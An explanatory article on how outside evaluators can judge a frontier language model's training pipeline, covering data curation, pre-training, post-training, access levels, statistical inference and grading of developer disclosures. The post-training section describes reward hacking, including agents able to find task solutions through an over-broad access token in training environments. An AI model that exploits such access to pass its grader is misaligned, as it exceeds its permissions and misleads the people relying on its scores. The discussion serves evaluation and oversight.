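# Evaluating a frontier language model's training pipeline from outside the developer

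## How a frontier model is made and what outsiders can reach

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and by repeating this it produces essays, computer code or the commands of an agent working at a terminal. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and a small number of companies make most of them. A model's abilities depend on its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights depend on a long sequence of choices about data, human judgements and rewards, called the training pipeline. Developers keep nearly all of it private. An outside evaluator is a person or body that judges a model's training without working for its developer or taking direction from it. Evaluators need to know what happens at each stage and which stages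 leave evidence that outsiders can obtain.

The pipeline is easiest to follow in a model whose developers have published it. With *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models along with their code, training logs, intermediate versions and much of their training data. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters. The team's pipeline is atypical in some respects, because it relied heavily on text written by other models and did not train the largest model on human preference data. The discussion below draws on other models for that stage.

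### Collecting and curating the data

Most raw text comes from crawling, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages. OpenAI runs a crawler named GPTBot, Anthropic runs one named ClaudeBot, and both also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Developers also use contracts and purchases to get text that is not on the open web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, mentions partnerships that give the company access to non-public archives. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists commercial licences and physical texts that the company acquired.

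Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model. It makes up about 10 trillion of the tokens (the small units of text that a model reads) in the *K2-Horizon* training data, and includes worked solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems. The team did not check those solutions against reference answers, arguing that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps. That choice is debatable, but it is typical of the decisions developers make at this stage, along with which sites to crawl and which archives to pay for. Good collection covers the subjects, languages and styles the model will meet later, from sources the developer may lawfully use, without too much repetition. Repetition is the usual problem with synthetic data. When the K2 team had a model write programming tasks, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", and the team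 had to remove the phrase. To catch less visible repetition, the team measured how well the text compressed, since a repetitive corpus shrinks more than a varied one.

The next step is curation, which means selecting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing the data before training. The K2 team ran three automatic classifiers over its web pages, sorted each score into 20 ordered buckets, and assigned each page a quality tier based on its highest bucket, so a page survived if any one classifier rated it highly. Deduplication removes repeated copies. When the same document appeared in two sources, the team kept the copy from the source it ranked higher. Mixing sets what share of training goes to web text, code, mathematics and so on.

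Good curation removes junk and repetition but keeps rare, useful material, and it gives each kind of text a share that suits the finished model. Those shares are easy to get wrong because developers test mixtures on small models. In *K2-Horizon*, a mixture rich in question-and-answer data did best in trials on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but the team's extrapolation ranked it last of three at about 31 billion. The team followed the extrapolation and chose a mixture with more web text. It did not train all three at full size, so nobody knows for certain that relying on the small trials would have been a mistake.

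Curation can also fail by leaving test questions or their answers in the training data. This is called contamination, and it makes a model's test scores overstate its ability. The K2 team searched for overlaps of eight tokens or more between its data and a large set of public tests, then deleted the documents that matched closely. The team says this method would miss paraphrased or translated questions.

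The contents of a training dataset depend heavily on curation. Three well-known public datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-baseline, all originate from Common Crawl but differ in how their makers filtered and deduplicated it, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025). So when a developer names Common Crawl as a source, an evaluator learns very little about what the model was trained on.

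Before training can start, the developer also needs a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The developer chooses the size and the sample, which for *K2-Horizon* were roughly 250,000 tokens and 25 gigabytes. Nearly a quarter of the sample was Arabic, because the team wanted the model to handle Arabic well. A good tokenizer needs few tokens for the text its users write. When a language or format takes too many, that text is slower and more expensive to process and fills the model's working space sooner. The K2 team's first tokenizer was less efficient than those of other open models on Python and on JSON, a common data format,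 so the team added more of both to the sample.

### Pre-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage uses most of the computing power. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. At each position it assigned a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program then adjusted the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

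The usual score for this is log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss: the average negative log probability per token on unseen text. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the words before it | Negative natural log |
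|---|---|---|
| I | 1/10 | 2.30 |
| really | 1/20 | 3.00 |
| like | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 1/50 | 3.91 |

The last column sums to 10.60, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 2.65. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 14, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/10, the log-perplexity would fall to 2.25.

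The loss is averaged over tokens, so a different tokenizer changes the number even if the model predicts the text equally well. Comparisons across models therefore often use bits per byte, which divides the total loss in bits by the text's length in bytes (about 0.66 for the sentence above). The definition also specifies "unseen" text. Text from the training data tends to receive higher probabilities than it otherwise would, which is the basis for membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. But a plain, predictable sentence also receives high probabilities, whether or not the model was trained on it. Any such test therefore has a false positive rate, which is how often it flags text that was not in the training data.

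At this stage the developer decides how large the model is, how many tokens it sees, and how big each adjustment should be. Good pre-training reaches a low loss for the computing power used, on the kinds of text that matter for later use. Training tends to go wrong by becoming unstable. *K2-Horizon* documents one episode in which the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 in the middle of the run. The team restarted from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before, but the loss kept jumping at nearly the same place. They got past it only by going back to a checkpoint about 3,500 steps earlier. Outsiders would presumably never hear of such an episode in a closed model.

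Many developers now finish with a phase of mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen data. The K2 team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this phase to increase how much text the model can handle at once and to introduce records of agents at work. The model that results, before post-training begins, is called the base model. It continues text fluently but has had little or no training in how to behave as an assistant. The line between base models and post-trained ones has become less clear, however. The K2 team mixed in instructions and conversations early, so it warns that its intermediate versions are not directly comparable with other developers' base models.

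### Post-training

Post-training shapes how the model behaves. It relies heavily on annotation, meaning the labels, ratings, demonstrations and grading rules that people produce for training. A common order is supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership inference, describes an open recipe that follows this order. The largest K2 model, however, went through reinforcement learning first.

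Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to pairs of a prompt and a good response, so that the model comes to imitate the responses. The developer chooses which tasks to demonstrate and who demonstrates them. OpenAI discloses that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of knowledge work, while the K2 team mostly used other companies' models as teachers. Demonstrations are good if they are correct, varied and close to what users will ask. Variety can fail in places where nobody thought to look. The K2 team varied its coding tasks with great care, but in every recorded demonstration the code sat in a folder named /workspace. The model then went looking for /workspace even where no such folder existed, and its pass rate on those tests fell by 40%. (The demonstrations in question entered during mid-training, which shows how far the two stages now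 overlap.)

Some qualities of an answer are easier to judge by comparison than to demonstrate. Preference data records which of two or more answers an annotator judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these records to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score *r*. Developers usually assume that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and they train the reward model so that this formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs.

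These methods require decisions about who compares the answers, what instructions they follow, and which comparisons to discard. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a filter for public preference datasets that keeps a pair only if its prompt is rated at least "good" for quality and, for most of the datasets, its reward score is above the bottom quarter. Good preference data reflects the instructions given to annotators, and a good reward model ranks new answers as a careful annotator would. If hurried annotators favour longer or more flattering answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and the language model then learns it from the reward model.

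In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a program, another model or a person, and its score is the reward. The K2 team had the model make a group of attempts at each task and compared each reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts in a group score the same, there is nothing to learn from them, so the team discards the group.

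Graders differ a lot in how much judgement they involve. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another open model, rewards come from checking mathematical answers against known results and running code against test cases. The K2 team also used such checks, but had a language model judge search results, office documents and some scientific answers. Small details of a grading rule can shape behaviour. On factual questions that have an answer, the K2 rule gives 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining, so guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the guess has more than a one-in-four chance of being right.

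A good grader gives high rewards only to work that does the task as intended. When a grader fails to do this, the model can get high rewards some other way, which is called reward hacking. For a time, an access token in the K2 team's training environments also gave access to the team's private code repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. A grader that checks only the final answer would not penalize an agent for using them.

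### Five kinds of access

Writers on auditing often classify access as white-, grey- or black-box, but they define these terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "white-box" for access to a model's weights and internal activity, and puts training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes the probabilities a model assigns in grey-box access, whereas the forensics paper uses the term for the logs and prompts of a company that deploys someone else's model. Naming what the evaluator has access to is clearer than using these labels.

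The public record is everything anyone can read without permission, such as legal disclosures, technical reports and documentation. Query access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the answers. Probability access also gives them the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Weight access means having the model's parameters, so the evaluator can run, inspect and retrain it on their own machines. Inside access covers a developer's staff, records, training data or unreleased models, usually under a confidentiality agreement. It does not automatically include the weights, since a reviewer may be shown every annotation guideline without receiving them.

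| Access | Parts of the pipeline it can bear on | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Collection and licensing, in outline; any stage the developer chooses to describe | Mixtures, annotation rules, graders |
| Query | Post-training, through behaviour; earlier stages through what the model knows or can recite | Which stage caused a behaviour |
| Probability | As above, plus pre-training loss and membership inference | Curation decisions, annotation |
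| Weight | As above, plus the tokenizer and internal structure; post-training in isolation if the base model is also available | The data, the annotators, the graders |
| Inside | Any stage, as far as the agreement reaches | Whatever the developer withholds or never recorded |

Outsiders can study most leading models only through the public record and by querying them. The public record contains little detail, especially about training data, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) documents. When outsiders query a deployed model, the safeguards around it can hide its capabilities, and usage caps can keep tests too small to be conclusive.

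Access to models' output probabilities has become scarce, judging by three scattered sources, two of them posts by users. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that GPT-5 series models return: log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language page on using Claude through OpenAI's programming tools, lists the log-probability field as always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer on Google's forum reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no probabilities, though the older 2.5 Flash does.

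Outsiders can access the weights of open-weight models, and the K2 team also released checkpoints from every stage of training. Outsiders can only query closed models unless the developer agrees to give them more access, and developers have set the terms of the few reviews that had inside access.

Developers usually don't offer the base model. For example, the default version listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is the finished reasoning model. This makes pre-training hard to evaluate, because post-training changes the probabilities and behavior that an evaluator would use to judge it. If a finished model answers questions about Bengali law badly, the cause may be too little data, a filter that removed Bengali pages, a tokenizer that splits the script into fragments, or a grader that rewarded confident guessing, and an evaluator can rarely tell which from the answers alone.

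## Turning a question about quality into a claim that can be tested

No test can answer the question "Is the annotation good?" as it stands, because "good" could mean that annotators agree with one another, that they follow their instructions closely, that they choose the answers an expert would choose, or that their labels produce a better model. A dataset can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites a finding that more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets contain disagreement, and that plain error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. An evaluator who measured quality by agreement would rate these datasets lower partly because they record real differences of opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some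 recorded choices may not reflect any preference at all.

The same problem affects pre-training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no settled definition there. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of filtering web text, 16 graduate students and professors judged whether about 500 documents belonged in a training set. Models trained on text chosen by the automatic filter that agreed most with these judges scored about 28.5% on the project's benchmarks, while models trained with several filters that agreed less scored more than 31%.

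The quality of data can depend on how much computing power the developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of raw Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text gave the worst results of the six with little computing power and the best with a lot.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend borrowing the procedure social scientists use to measure contested ideas such as democracy. The evaluator first narrows the vague concept to an explicit definition, then builds instruments that fit it, such as a scoring rule or guidelines for raters, and then takes measurements. Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets more people challenge it. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know how the scoring works can still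 object that a definition of "correct answer" doesn't account for repealed statutes.

### Six kinds of claim

Defining quality explicitly usually turns a question about a training pipeline into one of six kinds of claim. The examples below concern an invented developer whose model answers questions about Bengali law badly.

| Kind | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A certain legal handbook was in the training data. | A complete search of the data that does not find it |
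| Absence | Nothing from a certain court archive was in the training data. | One document from the archive |
| Proportion | Bengali made up less than 0.1% of pre-training tokens. | A count above 0.1% |
| Quality | In 90% of legal comparisons, annotators preferred the answer that a panel of Bengali-speaking lawyers prefers. | A lower rate in a random sample of comparisons |
| Cause | A grader that rewarded guessing made confident wrong answers more common. | Retraining with a different grader leaves them just as common |
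| Process | Two annotators with legal training rated each legal answer, as the developer's guidelines require. | Records of answers with only one rating |

People often treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. Finding the handbook in the training data would not show that it caused any particular answer. A developer can also follow its annotation procedure exactly and still get bad labels if the procedure is bad. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that even when tests give good evidence that a model has an ability, they do not by themselves establish how well it will do in practice.

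Almost everything in the right-hand column requires inside access. Without it, evaluators must rely on indirect evidence, such as how the model responds to passages from the handbook, and judge how much weight to give it.

### How far a result should change a belief

The standard way to do this is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

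The prior odds measure how plausible the claim was before the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the evaluator starts out 30% confident that the handbook was in the training data. The prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. A membership test catches 60% of true cases and has a false positive rate of 5%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 5.1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 84%. The table compares this result with one from a test that has a false positive rate of 50%, and with a negative result on the first test.

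| Result | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 5% false positive rate | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 | 5.14 | 84% |
| Positive, 50% false positive rate | 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Negative, 5% false positive rate | 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42 | 0.18 | 15% |

Both tests catch the same share of true cases, but a positive result on the worse one barely raises the evaluator's estimate above 30%. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough medical convention in which a ratio above 10 is large and one between 1 and 2 is minimal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. If a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its success is not evidence that a model is unsafe.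 Readers therefore need to know a test's false positive rate as well as the share of true cases it catches. For membership tests on closed models, the false positive rate is usually unknown.

The prior also matters a great deal. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a diabetes test with the same rates, 60% and 5%, in a population where 10% of people have the disease. A positive result raises the probability of diabetes only to 57%. Doctors can count how common diabetes is, but nobody has a comparable count of how often developers train on a given kind of book. The 30% above is therefore a judgement, and others may reasonably start from 5% or 70%. It seems best to publish the likelihood ratio separately so that readers can apply it to their own prior.

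Evaluators can multiply the ratios from several tests only if the tests tend to give wrong results for unrelated reasons. If the handbook is written in unusually predictable prose, two tests that both depend on predictability may both be wrong, so the second adds little evidence.

### Claims of absence

Suppose that an evaluator sends the model 3,000 random prompts designed to draw out text from the court archive, and none succeeds. If each prompt independently has a probability *p* of a hit, the probability of no hits in *n* prompts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest hit rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

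(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 3,000 prompts and no hits, it gives an upper limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, meaning that if the true hit rate were higher, 3,000 straight misses would happen less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications. The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the event gets rarer. By Kaur's figures, an evaluator needs about 300 prompts without a hit to rule out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out 0.01%.

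The limit applies only to the kind of prompt that the evaluator tested. If all 3,000 prompts were in English, the result would put no limit on how often the model might recite the archive when asked in Bengali. The limit extends to Bengali prompts only if the evaluator has some reason to think that the model responds similarly in both languages. Kaur found signs that this kind of similarity is often doubtful in safety testing. The prompts in two well-known benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries.

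The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they rarely are if the evaluator wrote a few templates and varied the wording. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%. Published zeros can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several from leading developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. If a developer reports 0% without the sample size, readers cannot calculate a limit.

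Even if the prompts drew out nothing, the archive may still have been in the data, since models do not reproduce most of their training data. (An evaluator who can sample the training data avoids this problem, because the limit then applies to the documents.) Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would be a model known to have been trained on a similar archive. Suppose the same prompts draw out text from that model 1% of the time. Then 3,000 misses would be practically impossible if the archive had been in the data, and the claim of absence would look very strong. But if the control's hit rate is only 0.01%, 3,000 misses would happen 74% of the time even with the archive in the data. Someone who began 30% confident that it was there should still be about 24% confident.

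### Why different pipelines can look the same

Even a well-measured behaviour may fit several explanations. Philosophers of science call this under-determination, meaning that the available evidence is not enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. A different kind of evidence, such as the number of pieces of fruit, could settle the question. If there are eight pieces, they must be six apples and two oranges.

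Different training pipelines can produce the same behaviour, so poor answers about Bengali law do not reveal which stage went wrong. Different pipelines can also produce the same pre-training loss. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, models trained on raw web pages at first had a higher loss than models trained on a filtered selection of those pages, but the larger raw-text models eventually reached a lower loss. Where the two curves cross, two models of the same size have the same average loss despite learning from different data. Outputs may not even determine a model's internal representations, let alone how it acquired them. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models that give almost identical probabilities but represent their inputs very differently.

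Failed predictions are also ambiguous, because every prediction depends on background assumptions. An evaluator might predict that if a filter removed Bengali web pages, the model will know little Bengali poetry. If the model knows plenty, the filter may still exist, and the model may have learned the poetry from books the developer licensed.

### Designs that narrow the candidates

One remedy is to use reference models with known training data. Mohri and colleagues could attribute differences in loss to filtering because they compared models of the same size trained on different data. An evaluator can also try out a test on reference models, where the right answer is already known. However, these models tend to be much smaller than frontier models. The largest in Mohri and colleagues' study had 7 billion parameters, and the study's results show that what holds with little computing power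 can reverse with more.

Comparing successive versions of a model can help locate the cause of a problem. If a model begins to bluff about Bengali law after an update, and its factual knowledge has otherwise stayed the same, a change in post-training is a more likely cause than a change in web crawling. This evidence is not conclusive, since developers usually change many things at once. The evaluator also has to be sure which version is answering. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a simple check that compares one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color" with answers previously collected from known models. With forty such answers, the check identified the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time.

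Matched controls, which should resemble the case under test in every respect except the one that matters, are easy to get wrong. Researchers have often estimated how often a membership test gives false alarms by trying it on articles written after the model's training data ended. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model may predict these articles less well simply because they mention new people and events. It proposes choosing the control at random instead. A news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it, and later compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities for numbers the site could have used but didn't. If the model never trained on the article, the real number has only a 1% chance of ranking in the top 10 out of 1,000, whatever else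 was in the training data. This method only works if the site adds the numbers before anyone crawls the page.

Finally, evaluators can commit to their predictions in advance. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of a false claim, each with a 5% false positive rate, has a 64% chance of at least one positive result and may be tempted to report only that one. Kaur therefore recommends that evaluators register their sampling method and decision rule before they see any results. Registered predictions are most useful where rival explanations predict different results. If a filter removed Bengali pages, the model should do badly on Bengali cookery and football as well as on law. If a grader rewarded guessing, the model should also make up answers about obscure law in English. Both explanations could be true, so the evaluator should also decide beforehand what to conclude if both predictions hold.

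## Grading what the developer discloses

The easiest evidence to get about a training pipeline is what the developer has already published about it. Most frontier models come with a system card, which mainly describes safety tests and usually has a paragraph or two on training. Some also have a technical report with more engineering detail, and EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Developers write all of these themselves, and outsiders can rarely confirm what is in them. Almost any developer would call its filtering rigorous, whether or not it was, so the word is almost no evidence that the filtering was rigorous.

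### Grading a sentence

An evaluator can grade a statement by asking whether it is specific enough to rule anything out, whether it names the model version, whether it gives quantities, and whether anyone outside the company could check it. The table grades five real statements this way. The three from OpenAI appear in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a collection of the company's disclosures that researchers scored point by point. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) quotes the Microsoft statement. The fifth comes from *K2-Horizon*.

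| Statement | Specific? | Names the version? | Quantities? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini on "diverse datasets" from the internet, partners, users and staff | Barely | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI crawls the web with GPTBot, which site owners can block | Yes | No | No | Yes, by site owners |
| OpenAI's data processing includes "rigorous filtering" | No | Yes | No | No |
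| Microsoft follows the law on personal information (its answer when a form asked about public data in Phi-4) | No | Yes | No | No |
| The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely, from the released logs and data |

OpenAI's description of its data sources scored 0 because the exact methods were unclear. OpenAI lists "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet", information from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The word "including" allows for any other source. The last phrase could cover ordinary users' chats, demonstrations by paid experts and perhaps text that researchers generated with a model. An evaluator would want to distinguish these. OpenAI uses the same description for its other o-series models, so it contains nothing specific to o3.

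The scorers' example of a good answer is no longer than OpenAI's answer. In it, an imaginary developer says that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates synthetic data, and that it uses no newly written human data and no data from its other products. Those exclusions make the statement testable, because a single contractor could refute it by proving that the developer had paid for demonstrations.

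The crawler statement earned its point. A site owner can search the server's logs for visits from GPTBot, block it, and see whether the visits stop. This test would not reveal a crawler under another name, or copies of the same pages that OpenAI obtained through Common Crawl. The site owner also can't tell which pages OpenAI kept for training. The statement is therefore good evidence about how OpenAI collects data, but very weak evidence about what any particular model was trained on.

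Naming a version does not always limit a disclosure to that version. OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra in the title of its statutory summary, dated 2 September 2026, but adds that the types and quantities of data disclosed also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI later trains an updated Astra on a new archive of legal texts, readers may be unable to learn this from the summary. It seems safest to treat the summary as evidence about the first release only.

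### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades disclosures in this way across the industry. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports about themselves, and the team compiled reports on another six from public documents. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

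The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14. No newer edition seems to have appeared.

Part of the fall from 58 is due to changes in the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. It also added companies that turned out to disclose little, including xAI. Comparing the same companies across years corrects for the added companies but not for the changed indicators. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, but Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report. Better evidence of a real decline comes from particular facts that companies no longer disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

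Companies disclosed especially little about data. The data acquisition category covers how a developer obtained its data, and the data properties category covers the amount, the mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or reconstruct it.

| Company | Data acquisition (12 indicators) | Data properties (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
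| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties. Their documents don't show, for example, whether a model was trained on enough Bengali. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

Data labour had its own category in earlier editions. In 2025 the team merged it into data acquisition, so data labour has no separate average. Three of the 12 acquisition indicators now deal with it: the main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions those sources received, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI 0 on all three.

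A high score means that a company disclosed a lot, not that its data is good. A developer can even earn the point on labour practices by stating that it does not know them, and the point on payments for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. These rules are sensible for measuring openness, but an evaluator would learn almost nothing about annotation quality from either answer.

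### The EU's public summary

Companies can ignore the Index, as ten of those contacted did, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the act. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

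The European Commission's template for disclosing training data is six pages long. The provider first identifies itself and the model, and gives the general size and type of the training data. It then describes the data sources, including public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data. If other models generated any of the synthetic data, the provider must identify them, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The last part covers data processing, especially copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

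The template is a poor fit for judging quality because its main purpose is to help people exercise their rights, such as copyright holders who suspect that a developer used their work. It does not require annotation guidelines, grading rules or the exact proportions of a data mixture. A provider only has to report the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The requirements for licensed data are also lighter, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*.

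The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. Its peer-reviewed method, which Blankvoort and colleagues describe, splits the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gave its name or whether it gave contact details. An assessor scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, and those about accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade. Optional fields count, so providers gain by answering them, but assessors leave out fields that do not apply to a model.

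This procedure has weaknesses. One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the result. Their lack of recorded disagreements is weaker evidence of reliability than the Index's 89.4%, because the second researcher had already seen the first one's scores. The lab also had no access to the training data, so "correctness" can hardly mean that the disclosures match that data. And a provider can get a high grade because the template requires little of it. Bria AI's summary for an image model got a B+ and an A, partly because the company trained only on licensed data.

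The grades also depend on how the lab combines its scores. Under the published method, a section's transparency score is the plain average of its four heading scores. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), the headings for general information score 47.5, 68.06, 100 and 94.44, which average 77.5, yet the section's score is 67.39. Headings with more questions probably counted for more. This may be reasonable, but it changes the score by about ten points, so small differences between models probably mean little.

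In January 2026 the researchers found only five summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The number grew as enforcement approached, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries, of which the lab had graded 38, and about 20 models that should have had one but apparently did not. Most of the graded summaries got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The template requires providers to list the domains they crawled, but the lab found that none had named the specific websites. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which of its dated releases they used, so nobody could look up which pages those releases contained.

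The lab also objected to hedged wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a given date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a technique for filtering illegal content, which would be true even if it never used the technique.

By December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries, graded 64 of them and listed 46 models without one. Here are some of the grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that the lab keeps updating:

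| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

These results do not match the Index very well. xAI tied for last in the Index, well behind Anthropic, but its Grok 4.5 does slightly better here than Claude Opus 5. IBM came first in the Index with Granite 3.3, but the lab lists four newer Granite models as lacking a summary. The two sets of results cover different models and different questions, so both can be right. Still, a company's reputation for openness is evidently not a reliable guide to what it has disclosed about its latest model.

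Legal penalties might make a statutory summary more credible than a system card. Fines for breaking the act can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a summary.

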